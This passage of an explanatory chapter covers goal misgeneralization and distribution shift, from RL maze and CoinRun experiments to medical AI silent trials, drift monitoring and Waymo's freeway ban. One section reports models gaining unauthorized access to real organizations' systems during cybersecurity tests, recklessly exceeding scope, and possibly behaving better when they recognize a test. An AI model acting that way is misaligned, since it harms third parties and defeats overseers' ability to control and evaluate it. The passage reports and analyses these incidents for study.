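A tool that can initiate clinical orders acts on the world, whereas models A and B only give answers. Researchers have found a failure much like model A's in agents, which are systems that choose one action after another. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions in an environment and training adjusts it to collect more reward. In goal misgeneralization, a trained agent stays capable in new conditions but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

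### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on computer-generated levels with the coin always at the right end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the enemies and reached the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

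The reward was correct throughout, since the agent earned nothing for reaching the end without the coin. But "move right" and "get the coin" led to the same behaviour on every training level. "Move right" is a proxy goal, a goal that leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended one in training but not elsewhere.

The agent might instead have been heading for the wall behind the coin. To check, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent kept going through it each of the 114 times it got there. The part of the system that predicts future reward had learned something different. It predicted the most reward just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

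Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents pursue it far more often, and doing so in more levels had a larger effect.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. During training, a partner visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. The researchers then replaced this partner with one that always takes a wrong order. The agent kept following, even though it lost reward at each wrong sphere and its input included those losses.

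When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down instead, the agent got stuck. Shah and colleagues don't count this as goal misgeneralization, because the agent could no longer do anything competently. Getting stuck was also less harmful than following the wrong partner, which led to a large negative total reward. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1.

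In their definition, an agent "pursues" a goal if its behaviour fits that goal, even if the agent does not represent the goal or want anything.

### Levels that distinguish the two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) turned such examples into a mathematical problem. In its main illustration, a mouse in a maze earns a reward for reaching cheese. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal.

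Each maze is a level, written θ, and the level space Θ contains all the levels under consideration. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Its return V(π; θ) is the average reward it collects on a level, with later rewards counting for less, on a scale from 0 to 1. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible return on that level:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Mazes with the cheese in the corner are of this kind, and training on them gives no signal against heading for the corner. A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than some amount C short of the best return for the true goal. When the cheese is elsewhere, for example, a mouse can go to the corner and stay there. (The definition requires only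 one such policy because another corner-seeking mouse might happen to run over the cheese on its way.)

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a distribution shift in which distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

### Maximizing average reward permits the wrong goal

Ordinary training searches for the policy with the highest average return on the training levels, but in practice it stops at a policy within some margin ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no larger than ε, at least one policy within that margin is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return for the true goal.

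The proof constructs this policy, which pursues the proxy goal on every level. On non-distinguishing levels, it loses nothing. On distinguishing levels, it pursues the goal in a way that loses more than C. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so it can't lose more than 1 on any level, and its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the margin. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels.

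Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes. A corner-seeking mouse scores 1 when the cheese is in the corner and 0 when it isn't, so it averages 0.99, while a cheese-seeking mouse averages 1. If training may stop with any mouse whose average is within 0.02 of the best, it may produce the corner-seeking one. That mouse's average drops to 0.10 when 90% of mazes have the cheese elsewhere.

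The theorem shows only that this can happen. It does not account for how easy each goal is to learn, which also affects which one an agent learns. If training were perfect, even a tiny share of levels that distinguish the goals would rule out the corner-seeking mouse.

### Minimax regret excludes it within the level space

The alternative is to choose the policy whose highest regret is as low as possible:

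min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ),

where Λ is any distribution over the levels in Θ. This is like training against an adversary that picks the levels. The corner-seeking mouse has an average regret of only 0.01 on the training mazes, but the adversary can present nothing but mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where its regret is 1.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum comes within ε of the best possible return on every distribution over Θ. The proof relies on the mouse seeing the whole maze, so that one policy can be optimal on every level and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of the minimax optimum then has a regret of at most ε on the worst distribution, and so on every other, including the one in deployment. Conversely, any policy that comes within ε of the best return on every distribution over Θ is within ε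 of the minimax optimum.

Regret resembles the worst-case risk used for medical models, but it measures how far a policy falls short of the best achievable score. The difference matters in mazes where the cheese is walled off, because every policy scores zero there. An adversary that looks for the lowest return will pick those mazes, which teach the mouse nothing, while one that looks for high regret will avoid them because regret there is also zero. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents to maximize worst-case return, the agents did badly even on ordinary levels.

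The developers don't need to anticipate the proxy goal, but they do have to include the position of the cheese among the things that can vary. If they let the cheese lie anywhere in the maze, the guarantee rules out the corner-seeking mouse.

### The maze experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three small maze environments. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

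| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Share at which ordinary training succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |

In the third environment, each chest takes one key. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, and an agent that tried to collect every key wasted time.

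With smaller shares of distinguishing levels, the ordinary agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels. On the distinguishing levels they kept their abilities but pursued the wrong goal, reaching the corner or the dish, or piling up keys.

The regret-based methods store the levels where the agent seems to lose the most and train on them more often. ACCEL, the more advanced of the two, also edits stored levels, for example by moving a wall. In the main experiments, ACCEL could copy and vary distinguishing levels but could not create them by editing other levels.

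These methods often worked at shares where ordinary training failed. In the corner environment, all of them succeeded at 1%. The strongest version of ACCEL succeeded in all three environments at every positive share tested, even 1 in 100,000. But it used a separate program to calculate the best possible return on each level, which developers will rarely have.

Without knowing the highest possible return on a level, a method has to estimate regret from the best return the agent has achieved there so far. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests environment. The agent rarely found a high return in levels with few chests, so the estimates missed much of its regret and steered training towards the wrong levels. The theorem covers policies close to the minimax optimum, which the available methods don't always find.

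Developers can't take a general target from these thresholds, which differ tenfold across three similar mazes. In CoinRun, 2% was enough to make a large difference. The researchers also made the dish artificially conspicuous, repeating it six times in the agent's input to get a clearer case of failure.

### When no training level distinguishes the goals

If the share of distinguishing levels is zero, a method that only replays levels from the training distribution can't find any. ACCEL has the same problem if its edits can't create one. But when Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese to a random place, ACCEL learned the right goal even with a share of zero, because the edits created the levels that the training distribution lacked.

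If the original training data contains no levels that distinguish the two goals, training can still succeed if the developers can build some. If they can't, both goals fit every level the agent could train on. The two-worlds argument then applies, because the designers might have intended either goal, and identical training would produce the same agent in both cases. The minimax theorem still holds, but only for levels in Θ.

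The proof also requires the reward to be correct on the distinguishing levels. Suppose a programming error rewards the mouse for reaching the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. The corner-seeking mouse then has no regret in those mazes, while the cheese-seeking mouse has a lot. An adversary that seeks high regret would then train the wrong goal into the agent more thoroughly than ordinary training does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such rare situations. Medical labels can have the same problem. Epic, for example, dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened.

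In the paper *CoinRun* (2023), an agent first trained with the coin always on the right, then kept learning on new levels in the test environment without reward information. It reportedly generalized to the correct goal. This relaxes the need for a correct reward on the new levels, but the agent still had access to them.

### Matching the mazes to the X-rays

The parts of the two problems correspond as follows.

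| Mouse in a maze | X-ray model |
|---|---|
| All distributions over the level space Θ | Declared set U |
| Mix of mazes in deployment | Patients at one hospital |
| Proxy goal: go to the corner | Spurious correlation: the scanner tag matches the diagnosis |
| Distinguishing level | Image whose tag points to the wrong diagnosis |
| Highest regret over Θ | Worst-case risk over U |

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, treat both kinds of failure as misgeneralization. Their example is an image classifier that learns to associate insects with foliage and then fails on insects against unusual backgrounds. Langosco and colleagues also see the resemblance, but find it hard to tell whether a classifier's abilities or its goal failed to carry over.

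The analogy is imperfect. A cheese-seeking mouse does at least as well as a corner-seeking one in every maze, so the designers lose no performance by insisting on the right goal, whereas model B makes four times as many mistakes as model A at the first hospital. Better ordinary training would push the mouse towards the cheese as long as a few mazes distinguished the goals, but it would push the X-ray model further towards the tag. The maze example is closer to D'Amour and colleagues' underspecified models, which perform equally well on the test set but differently elsewhere.

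The mouse can also see where the cheese is, whereas a single X-ray doesn't show how the hospital assigns patients to scanners. If the tag always agrees with the diagnosis at one hospital and never does at another, the best rule for each hospital makes no mistakes, but the two rules are opposites. The tag carries no information across the two hospitals combined, so any single model must average at least 20% error, and its regret is at least 20 percentage points at one of them.

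Model B's regret never exceeds 20 points, so B is also optimal by this standard. But the bound is much weaker than the one for the mouse, whose regret can be close to zero everywhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to agents that can't see everything about a level, adding a term to the bound for this kind of unavoidable regret.

### Whether competence changes the value of a guarantee

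Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad situations, while an incompetent agent causes only accidents. A classifier that fails only gives a wrong answer, and usually someone decides how to act on it.

The contrast is weaker than it seems. At a hospital where the tag always misleads, model A is wrong about every patient, which is worse than an incompetent model that guesses. The agent differs from model A because it takes many actions in a row, so the damage can build up, and because its actions can change the conditions it works in.

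Another game from Shah and colleagues illustrates the second point. An agent earns reward by collecting apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy the monsters. The agent was trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields were useful. In episodes of 200 steps, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, and this one then kept collecting shields even though it collected fewer apples as a result. The game was unchanged except for its length, and the agent itself caused the distribution shift by destroying the monsters. Training on episodes of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, prevented the problem. A declared set for an agent therefore has to include the situations its own actions can create.

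This affects how much of the total risk a guarantee removes, though not whether the guarantee is true inside the declared set. Suppose a guarantee lowers the average loss inside the set from 0.3 to 0.1, and 1% of cases fall outside it. For a classifier that errs in 40% of the outside cases, the overall loss falls from 0.301 to 0.103, or about two thirds. For an agent that causes a loss of 100 in each outside case, it falls from 1.297 to 1.099, or about 15%. The guarantee prevents the same amount of harm for both systems but leaves most of the agent's risk in place.

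A small ε can also allow a large harm. The theorems scale all returns to between 0 and 1. If 0 stands for a catastrophe and every ordinary outcome lies between 0.99 and 1, a policy with a regret of 0.01 could cause a catastrophe in one run out of a hundred.

Developers of agents can sometimes declare a much wider range of shifts than a medical company can, because a program can generate millions of mazes but not new hospitals. This advantage is greatest when the agent will work in an environment close to the simulator.

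### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in its cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve secret information from a target machine. The declared condition was a simulation, and the instructions said the models had no internet access. But a configuration error had left them connected to the internet, and they gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

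Anthropic's view of these events changed over the summer. Its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), appeared in July and treated them as closer to operational failures, in which the models mistook real targets for part of the exercise. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both a security failure and problems with the models' behaviour. The September assessment names two such problems, biased reasoning and recklessness. The models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the internet was real, and they were willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic also concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said.

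This was an undeclared shift. Anthropic had never tested behaviour in a cybersecurity exercise that had conflicting signs of whether it was real and no solution within its permitted scope. Good behaviour in earlier tests therefore did not guarantee good behaviour in this exercise, and the company writes that it did not anticipate the incidents in its pre-release testing.

Whether the incidents count as goal misgeneralization depends on why the models carried on. If a model wrongly inferred that it had permission, it misjudged its situation. If it would have carried on with or without permission, "finish the task" describes its behaviour better than "finish the task within its limits". Anthropic investigated this by replaying parts of the incidents with altered evidence, which is much like building levels that distinguish between two possible goals.

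Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company, and it acted on the target in about 69% of replays. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference (67%). A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, with the remaining actions mostly limited to reading data, and a forceful instruction reduced it to zero. This looks more like a mistaken, unchecked assumption about permission than a wrong goal. Claude Mythos 5's behavior is closer to goal misgeneralization. Clearer signs that the environment was real barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Even so, Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents that a model had goals beyond its assigned task.

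Training offers another parallel. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, which the company suggests may bias models towards assuming they are in a simulation when unsure. Reckless work in a simulation harms nobody outside it, so these environments may do little to distinguish finishing a task from finishing it safely.

Anthropic had some environments that separated the two by giving the model an impossible task and rewarding it only for accepting that the task was impossible. It left early versions of these environments out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. Anthropic now considers that a mistake. A version trained with more of these environments averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The improvement is consistent with the maze results, though Anthropic measured it in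 simulated scenarios.

This kind of behaviour can occur without a configuration error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately enabled internet access. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations.

Anthropic has since added the missing condition to its tests, using a simulated internet. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the program running the test tries to provoke bad behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better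 because of improved training or because they recognized that they were being tested, and the second possibility makes test results a weaker guide to behaviour in ordinary use.

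## Finding unnamed shifts before deployment

Anthropic built its simulated internet only after its models had entered real systems. Developers would rather find such conditions before release, and they have several ways to identify more shifts to design and test for.

### Hazard analysis under ISO 14971

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. In an early edition, ISO (2000) called one step "identification of known or foreseeable hazards". The current edition from ISO (2019) has a clause on a device's intended use and its "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Two further clauses cover the characteristics that affect safety and the hazards themselves (Craven, 2025, in *MedCon*).

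The standard requires makers to consider misuse only if they could reasonably foresee it. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy, this includes users who predictably ignore the safety instructions or lack training, and people who reuse a lancet.

A hospital that sends smoothed images to model B isn't misusing it, so the maker would have to find this shift while identifying hazards. BSI's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* names three structured methods. Fault tree analysis works backwards from a harm. A missed disease could result from a lesion that doesn't show in the image, which might happen because the X-ray dose was low or because software had smoothed the lesion away. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) applies prompts such as "more", "less" and "other than" to each step of a process, so "less detail in the image" would come up early. Failure mode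 and effects analysis (FMEA) examines how each part or step of a system can fail.

FMEA is the least suited to distribution shift. Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to risk management for medical devices and ISO 14971* notes that FMEA covers only fault conditions, while ISO 14971 also covers normal ones. In Grampian, an ordinary software upgrade tripled Mia's recall rate without anything breaking, so a team looking only for faults could have missed it.

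All three methods depend on what the participants know. A physicist who has worked with mammograms might soon suggest smoothing, while a team of programmers might stop at "poor image quality", which is too vague to test. The methods also don't show how much is missing from the finished list. And people can disagree about what was reasonable to foresee, as with the upgrade in Grampian.

### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

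ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) is a car industry standard for hazards that arise when nothing is broken. It addresses the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from an incomplete specification or inadequate system performance. For example, a car's camera may work properly while its software fails to recognize a lorry lying on its side.

Ansys' *What is SOTIF* explains that the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are safe.

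| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Tests show that the car copes | Developers have to improve the car or restrict its use |
| Unknown | No harm results, but nobody has evidence of safety | Developers have to discover the scenario before they can fix it |

"Unknown" includes both unforeseen shifts and foreseeable ones that the developers overlooked. According to Ansys, the priority is to discover unknown unsafe scenarios.

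Discovering scenarios is not enough to meet the ISO standard. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, developers have to show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to encounter further unknown, unsafe ones. The standard has a separate clause on evaluating this second risk. The evaluation requires an argument about how often the car will meet conditions that nobody has listed, which hazard analysis can't provide.

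### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a finished model runs on current patients, but clinicians don't see its output. In *STEP*, Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) describe problems that such trials can reveal and past data may hide. A hospital's live data may differ in form from the research copy, or a value in the old records may not exist yet when the model has to produce its output. A silent trial can expose a shift that nobody has named, provided the shift is already present at the hospital.

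Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe their Toronto model, which used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage that would require surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-out images from the original dataset, but 0.50, no better than guessing, in a silent trial on 523 kidneys. In that trial, it flagged every kidney as blocked.

The main cause of the poor performance was the file format. The training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the unchanged model's AUROC rose to 0.84. They had first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the blockage on the right side, but adding age and side to the model's inputs raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

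Few clinicians would have listed a file format as a hazard. The silent trial revealed a problem, but the researchers still had to find the cause, and their first explanation was mostly wrong. The repair was also incomplete. At the preset threshold, the model correctly cleared only 26% of unblocked kidneys, compared with 69% in the original test. After retraining on the first trial's data as well, it cleared 52% in a second trial.

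Other silent trials have found smaller drops in performance. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a three-month trial in 2025 of a system that finds side effects of cancer immunotherapy in clinical notes. The system performed worse on the trial's 884 notes than on past records, which the researchers attribute to changes in documentation and in the mix of cases. Its grading of the side effects matched human review for 62% of the notes.

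A model that does well in a trial at one hospital may do worse at others. The model EAGLE predicts from images of lung tumours whether they have a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of treatment. Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, trained it on 5,174 slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. In a four-month silent trial at the same hospital, its AUROC was 0.890 on 197 samples, almost the same as the 0.896 on earlier samples of the same type. This is good evidence that EAGLE works on later patients there. But on past slides from other institutions, its AUROC ranged from 0.772 to 0.884.

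Rakaee, Nassar and colleagues (2026), in *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction*, independently tested EAGLE on 1,759 patients at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. EAGLE's AUROC was 0.83 overall but 0.68 among Asian patients (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.78). The gap did not appear to be explained by a difference in how common the mutation was. About 95 patients, or 5%, were Asian. At the same share, the silent trial in New York would have included about 11 Asian patients, too few to reveal the problem reliably.

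A model's performance can vary greatly between hospitals. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* reviewed 84 studies of intensive-care models. At new hospitals, AUROC was 0.037 lower on average, but individual changes ranged from a fall of 0.391 to a rise of 0.140. A hospital therefore has good reason to run its own silent trial, even if the model passed one elsewhere.

Live data also include cases that researchers would leave out of a test set. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) reports on models that analyse X-ray videos of the heart's arteries. Over about six weeks at the Montreal Heart Institute, 92 of 607 jobs (15%) failed, all because the patient's file contained no images of the required type. A test set made up only of suitable images, like the gradable photographs in the Thai eye-screening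 study, would not have shown these failures.

Silent trials cannot show how people will respond to a model's advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a tool that checked clinicians' decisions during visits. Researchers who watched clinicians at work found that slow computer systems delayed the tool's feedback, which testing before deployment had not revealed. A silent trial could have logged the delays but not what clinicians did while they waited.

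Researchers also have to wait for the correct answers before they can measure accuracy. For EAGLE, full genetic sequencing took a median of 18 days, but for a model that predicts survival, the wait might be years. And a silent trial can't detect changes that happen after it ends, such as a scanner upgrade.

Silent trials are becoming more common. Campanella, Croken and colleagues cite a review that found 75 of them in 16 countries. But according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, the wider research on evaluating models after development has inconsistent terms and varied designs, which makes results harder to compare.

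### Automated search for failures

A program can also search for error slices, which are groups of cases in which a model makes unusually many mistakes. *CB-SLICE* (2026) describes several ways to find them. A neural network represents each image as a list of numbers, with similar lists for images it treats alike. One method, GEORGE, uses these lists to cluster the images within each class, such as "sick" or "healthy". Another, Domino, groups images with similar mistakes and retrieves a written description of each group.

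Such a search could have exposed model A's flaw before the model left the first hospital. Of 500 sick patients there, 25 have the outpatient clinic's tag, and A misses all 25. If a program grouped these patients, the developers could discover that A relies on the tag. But the same search would not reveal model B's problem with the new image-processing software, because the hospital doesn't have any images from that software yet.

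The search can still help other hospitals by finding combinations that nobody had thought to check. If it shows that a model often fails on patients who have both of two particular diseases, a hospital with many such patients could anticipate a problem.

Searching many groups also produces false alarms. For example, 100 patient characteristics form 4,950 pairs. If a model were equally accurate for everyone and researchers tested every pair at the usual 5% significance level, about 250 pairs would look like weaknesses by chance. Researchers therefore need to correct for the number of tests or check the suspicious groups on new data.

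The written descriptions can also mislead. *CB-SLICE* argues that many methods get them from a separate model, so they may not reflect how the model under test makes its decisions. It instead works with models that identify concepts people can understand and then use them to reach an answer.

Some newer methods start with guesses about what might go wrong. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to help generate possible failure patterns, and a model that handles both images and text to look for them in particular parts of the images. This could help with foreseeable shifts that a team has overlooked, since the language model's training data may include old papers and incident reports that the team never read. But the method can confirm a pattern only if the available images contain it.

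*FailureAtlas* (2025) avoids this limit for programs that generate images from text, because researchers can write new prompts instead of relying on a fixed dataset. Researchers can likewise create new mazes, as the regret-based search over levels showed. Medical developers have less freedom, because they can smooth existing X-rays or change the contrast, but a search over such alterations covers only the kinds they have programmed.

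### Estimating what is still unseen

However long the list becomes, developers need some idea of what it leaves out. Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%.

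The trials have to be independent. Suppose the 300 trials are patients at three hospitals. If failures depend on something about the hospital, such as its scanners, there are only three independent trials. The approximation is poor for such a small n, but the exact formula gives a bound of 63%, so the system could still fail at more than half of all hospitals. To bring this bound below 5%, developers would need to test the system at 59 randomly chosen hospitals and see no failures.

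When a system has already failed in several ways, the Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next failure will be of a new type. Suppose developers have logged 200 failures, and 30 of them are of types that occurred only once. The estimate is then

number of types seen once / number of failures = 30/200 = 15%.

If we compare each of the 200 failures with the other 199, exactly 30 are of a type that appears nowhere else. So if the next failure comes from the same process, it has about a 15% chance (30/200) of being a new type.

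Let pᵢ be the probability that a failure is of type i. The expected number of types seen exactly once in n failures is the sum of n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all types. Dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the probability that the last of n failures is of a type absent from the first n − 1. With 200 failures, this is close to the probability that the next failure will be of a new type.

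Developers can turn this into a risk per patient. If the 200 failures occurred in 20,000 cases, the system fails in 1% of cases. Since about 15% of future failures will be of a new type, developers should expect a new type of failure in roughly one case in 670.

The estimate depends on how failure types are defined. Putting every scanner problem in one category leaves few types that occur only once, so the estimate will be low. Treating each combination of scanner and software version as a separate type will make it higher. The categories should therefore be fixed before anyone looks at the log. The log also has to include failures that are hard to notice, or the estimate will cover only the obvious ones.

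Both estimates assume that future cases come from the same process as past ones. The rule of three uses a single failure rate p for both the trials and later use. The Good-Turing estimate treats the next failure as interchangeable with any failure in the log. A distribution shift can make either assumption false.

Suppose the system with 300 successful trials goes into use, and 10% of its cases come from new image-processing software. The trials limit the failure rate on the other 90% to about 1%, but the system could fail on every image from the new software. Its overall failure rate could therefore be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or about 11%.

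The Good-Turing estimate can be just as far off. Suppose the 200 logged failures are model B's errors before a hospital installs the software, which then doubles B's error rate from 20% to 40%. If the additional errors count as a new type, they make up half of all errors. Of the other half, 15% will also be new, so the chance that the next error is of a new type is about 58%. No calculation from the log alone could have given this figure, because the log would be the same whether or not the hospital was about to install the software.

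Developers can partly address this by counting changes instead of patients. Suppose a group of hospitals has recorded 40 software upgrades and equipment changes, none of which made a model noticeably worse. If these changes were independent, the 95% upper bound on the share of harmful changes is about 7%. The bound applies to future changes only if they resemble past ones, which is plausible for routine upgrades but not for a pandemic. The method also requires hospitals to record harmless changes, which they now have little reason to do.

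### Waymo and the construction closures

Even a complete list of conditions would not be enough if the system handled one of them badly. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes another incident, in which a car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic.

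Roadworks are among the easiest driving conditions to name, and Waymo already knew that they were a problem. Technopolis News reports that similar incidents on May 18 had led to an earlier restriction and corrective steps. The cars still entered construction zones again, which the DMV called an imminent hazard to public safety. By then, this had been what ISO 21448 calls a known unsafe scenario for almost six months.

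The label "construction closure" may be too broad to guide testing. It covers cones, barriers, flashing signs and workers directing traffic, in layouts that can change overnight. A correction that works for some layouts may fail for others, much as tests on two scanners don't guarantee accuracy on a third. The failure could also have had another cause, such as a programming error, which listing more layouts would not have fixed.

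A system can fail this way and still have a good average record. A self-driving car, for example, could mishandle most freeway construction closures and still have few crashes per mile, because closures make up a small part of all driving.

The DMV's order covers Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It will stay in force until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo also paused freeway rides outside California. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). The cars still carry passengers on city streets, where they can encounter roadworks.

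## Monitoring, abstention and limits on use after deployment

Limits on use, drift monitoring and abstention all work without anyone identifying the next shift in advance. California's order, for example, keeps Waymo's cars off the freeways whatever the layout of the next construction site. Drift monitoring uses statistical checks to detect changes during use. In abstention, a system declines to answer and passes the case to a person or another procedure. These measures require enough data to notice a change and someone to take over when the system stops.

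### Comparing new patients with old ones

A two-sample test assesses whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one measurement at a time. For example, a hospital could use it to compare the body temperatures of a batch of recent patients with those of a large reference group from before deployment.

1. For each temperature, find the share of patients at or below it in each group.
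2. Find the largest gap between the two shares. If 60% of the reference group and 40% of the recent patients are at or below 37°C, and no other temperature gives a bigger difference, the gap is 20 points.
3. Calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap that large if nothing had changed.
4. Report a shift if this probability is below a chosen level, such as 5%.

A hospital that ran this test on 34 independent measurements would have an 83% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction lowers this chance by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, so a measurement raises an alarm only if its p-value is below about 0.0015.

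In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) describe a system that uses this procedure in monitoring and updating medical AI. Its drift score is the share of measurements with a significant shift. A score from 0.30 to 0.70 counts as minor drift, and a score above 0.90 raises an alarm about the model in use. They tested the score on intensive-care records from two hospitals. For each batch size, they drew 100 batches from each hospital and compared them with a reference group from the first hospital. The AUC (also called AUROC) is the chance that a random batch from the second hospital scores higher than one from the first.

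| Patients per batch | AUC | Second-hospital batches detected at 0.30 | Their average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0% | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0% | 0.08 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.15 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 11% | 0.27 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.54 |

No batch from the first hospital reached 0.30, so there were no false alarms. No batch from the second reached 0.90.

With 100 patients, the score separated the hospitals perfectly but never crossed the lower threshold. Mia had a similar problem in Grampian, where it ranked patients well but its threshold was badly wrong. Here the problem arises because smaller gaps become significant as batches grow. If the reference group is much larger than the batch, a measurement needs a gap of roughly 38 points to be significant with 25 patients, 19 points with 100 and 8.5 points with 500. The second hospital's score therefore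 rose with batch size, although its patients were no more unusual. A unit that admits 50 patients a month would wait ten months for a batch of 500. It could set a lower threshold for small batches, but without knowing what the next shift will look like.

The absence of false alarms in the 100 batches is also limited evidence of a low false-alarm rate. Even if the batches had been independent, the true rate could be as high as 3%. At that rate, a hospital that checked every month would have about a 31% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

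A drift score can show that data from a different hospital have shifted without showing that the shift harms the model's performance. AEGIS separately checks how well the model in use performs on each new batch. In one simulated update with data from the second hospital, the drift score was 0.41, but AEGIS raised no alarm about the model.

### Shifts in combinations and in the mix of patients

Tests on one measurement at a time can miss a change in how the measurements relate to each other, as Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge. Such a change raises the error of model A, which follows the scanner tag, from 5% at the first hospital to 50% at the second. At both hospitals, half of the images carry the ward's tag and half show the lesion feature, so each signal would pass a separate test. But the two signals point to the same diagnosis in 77% of images at the first hospital and only 50% at the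 second, a change that a test on the combination could detect.

One way to test combinations is to train a neural network to tell old images from new ones. If it does better than chance on images not used in training, the two sets differ. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, tried this in a retrospective simulation with 130,486 retinal images. They changed the mix of patients and images, then measured how often the test detected the change.

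With 500 images to train the network and 500 to test it, the method detected every simulated shift in image quality or the presence of other diseases. A shift in patients' sex was much harder to detect, and even 30,000 training images gave a detection rate of only 79%. Images of worse quality than any in the original data were the easiest to detect and required about 150 images from each set.

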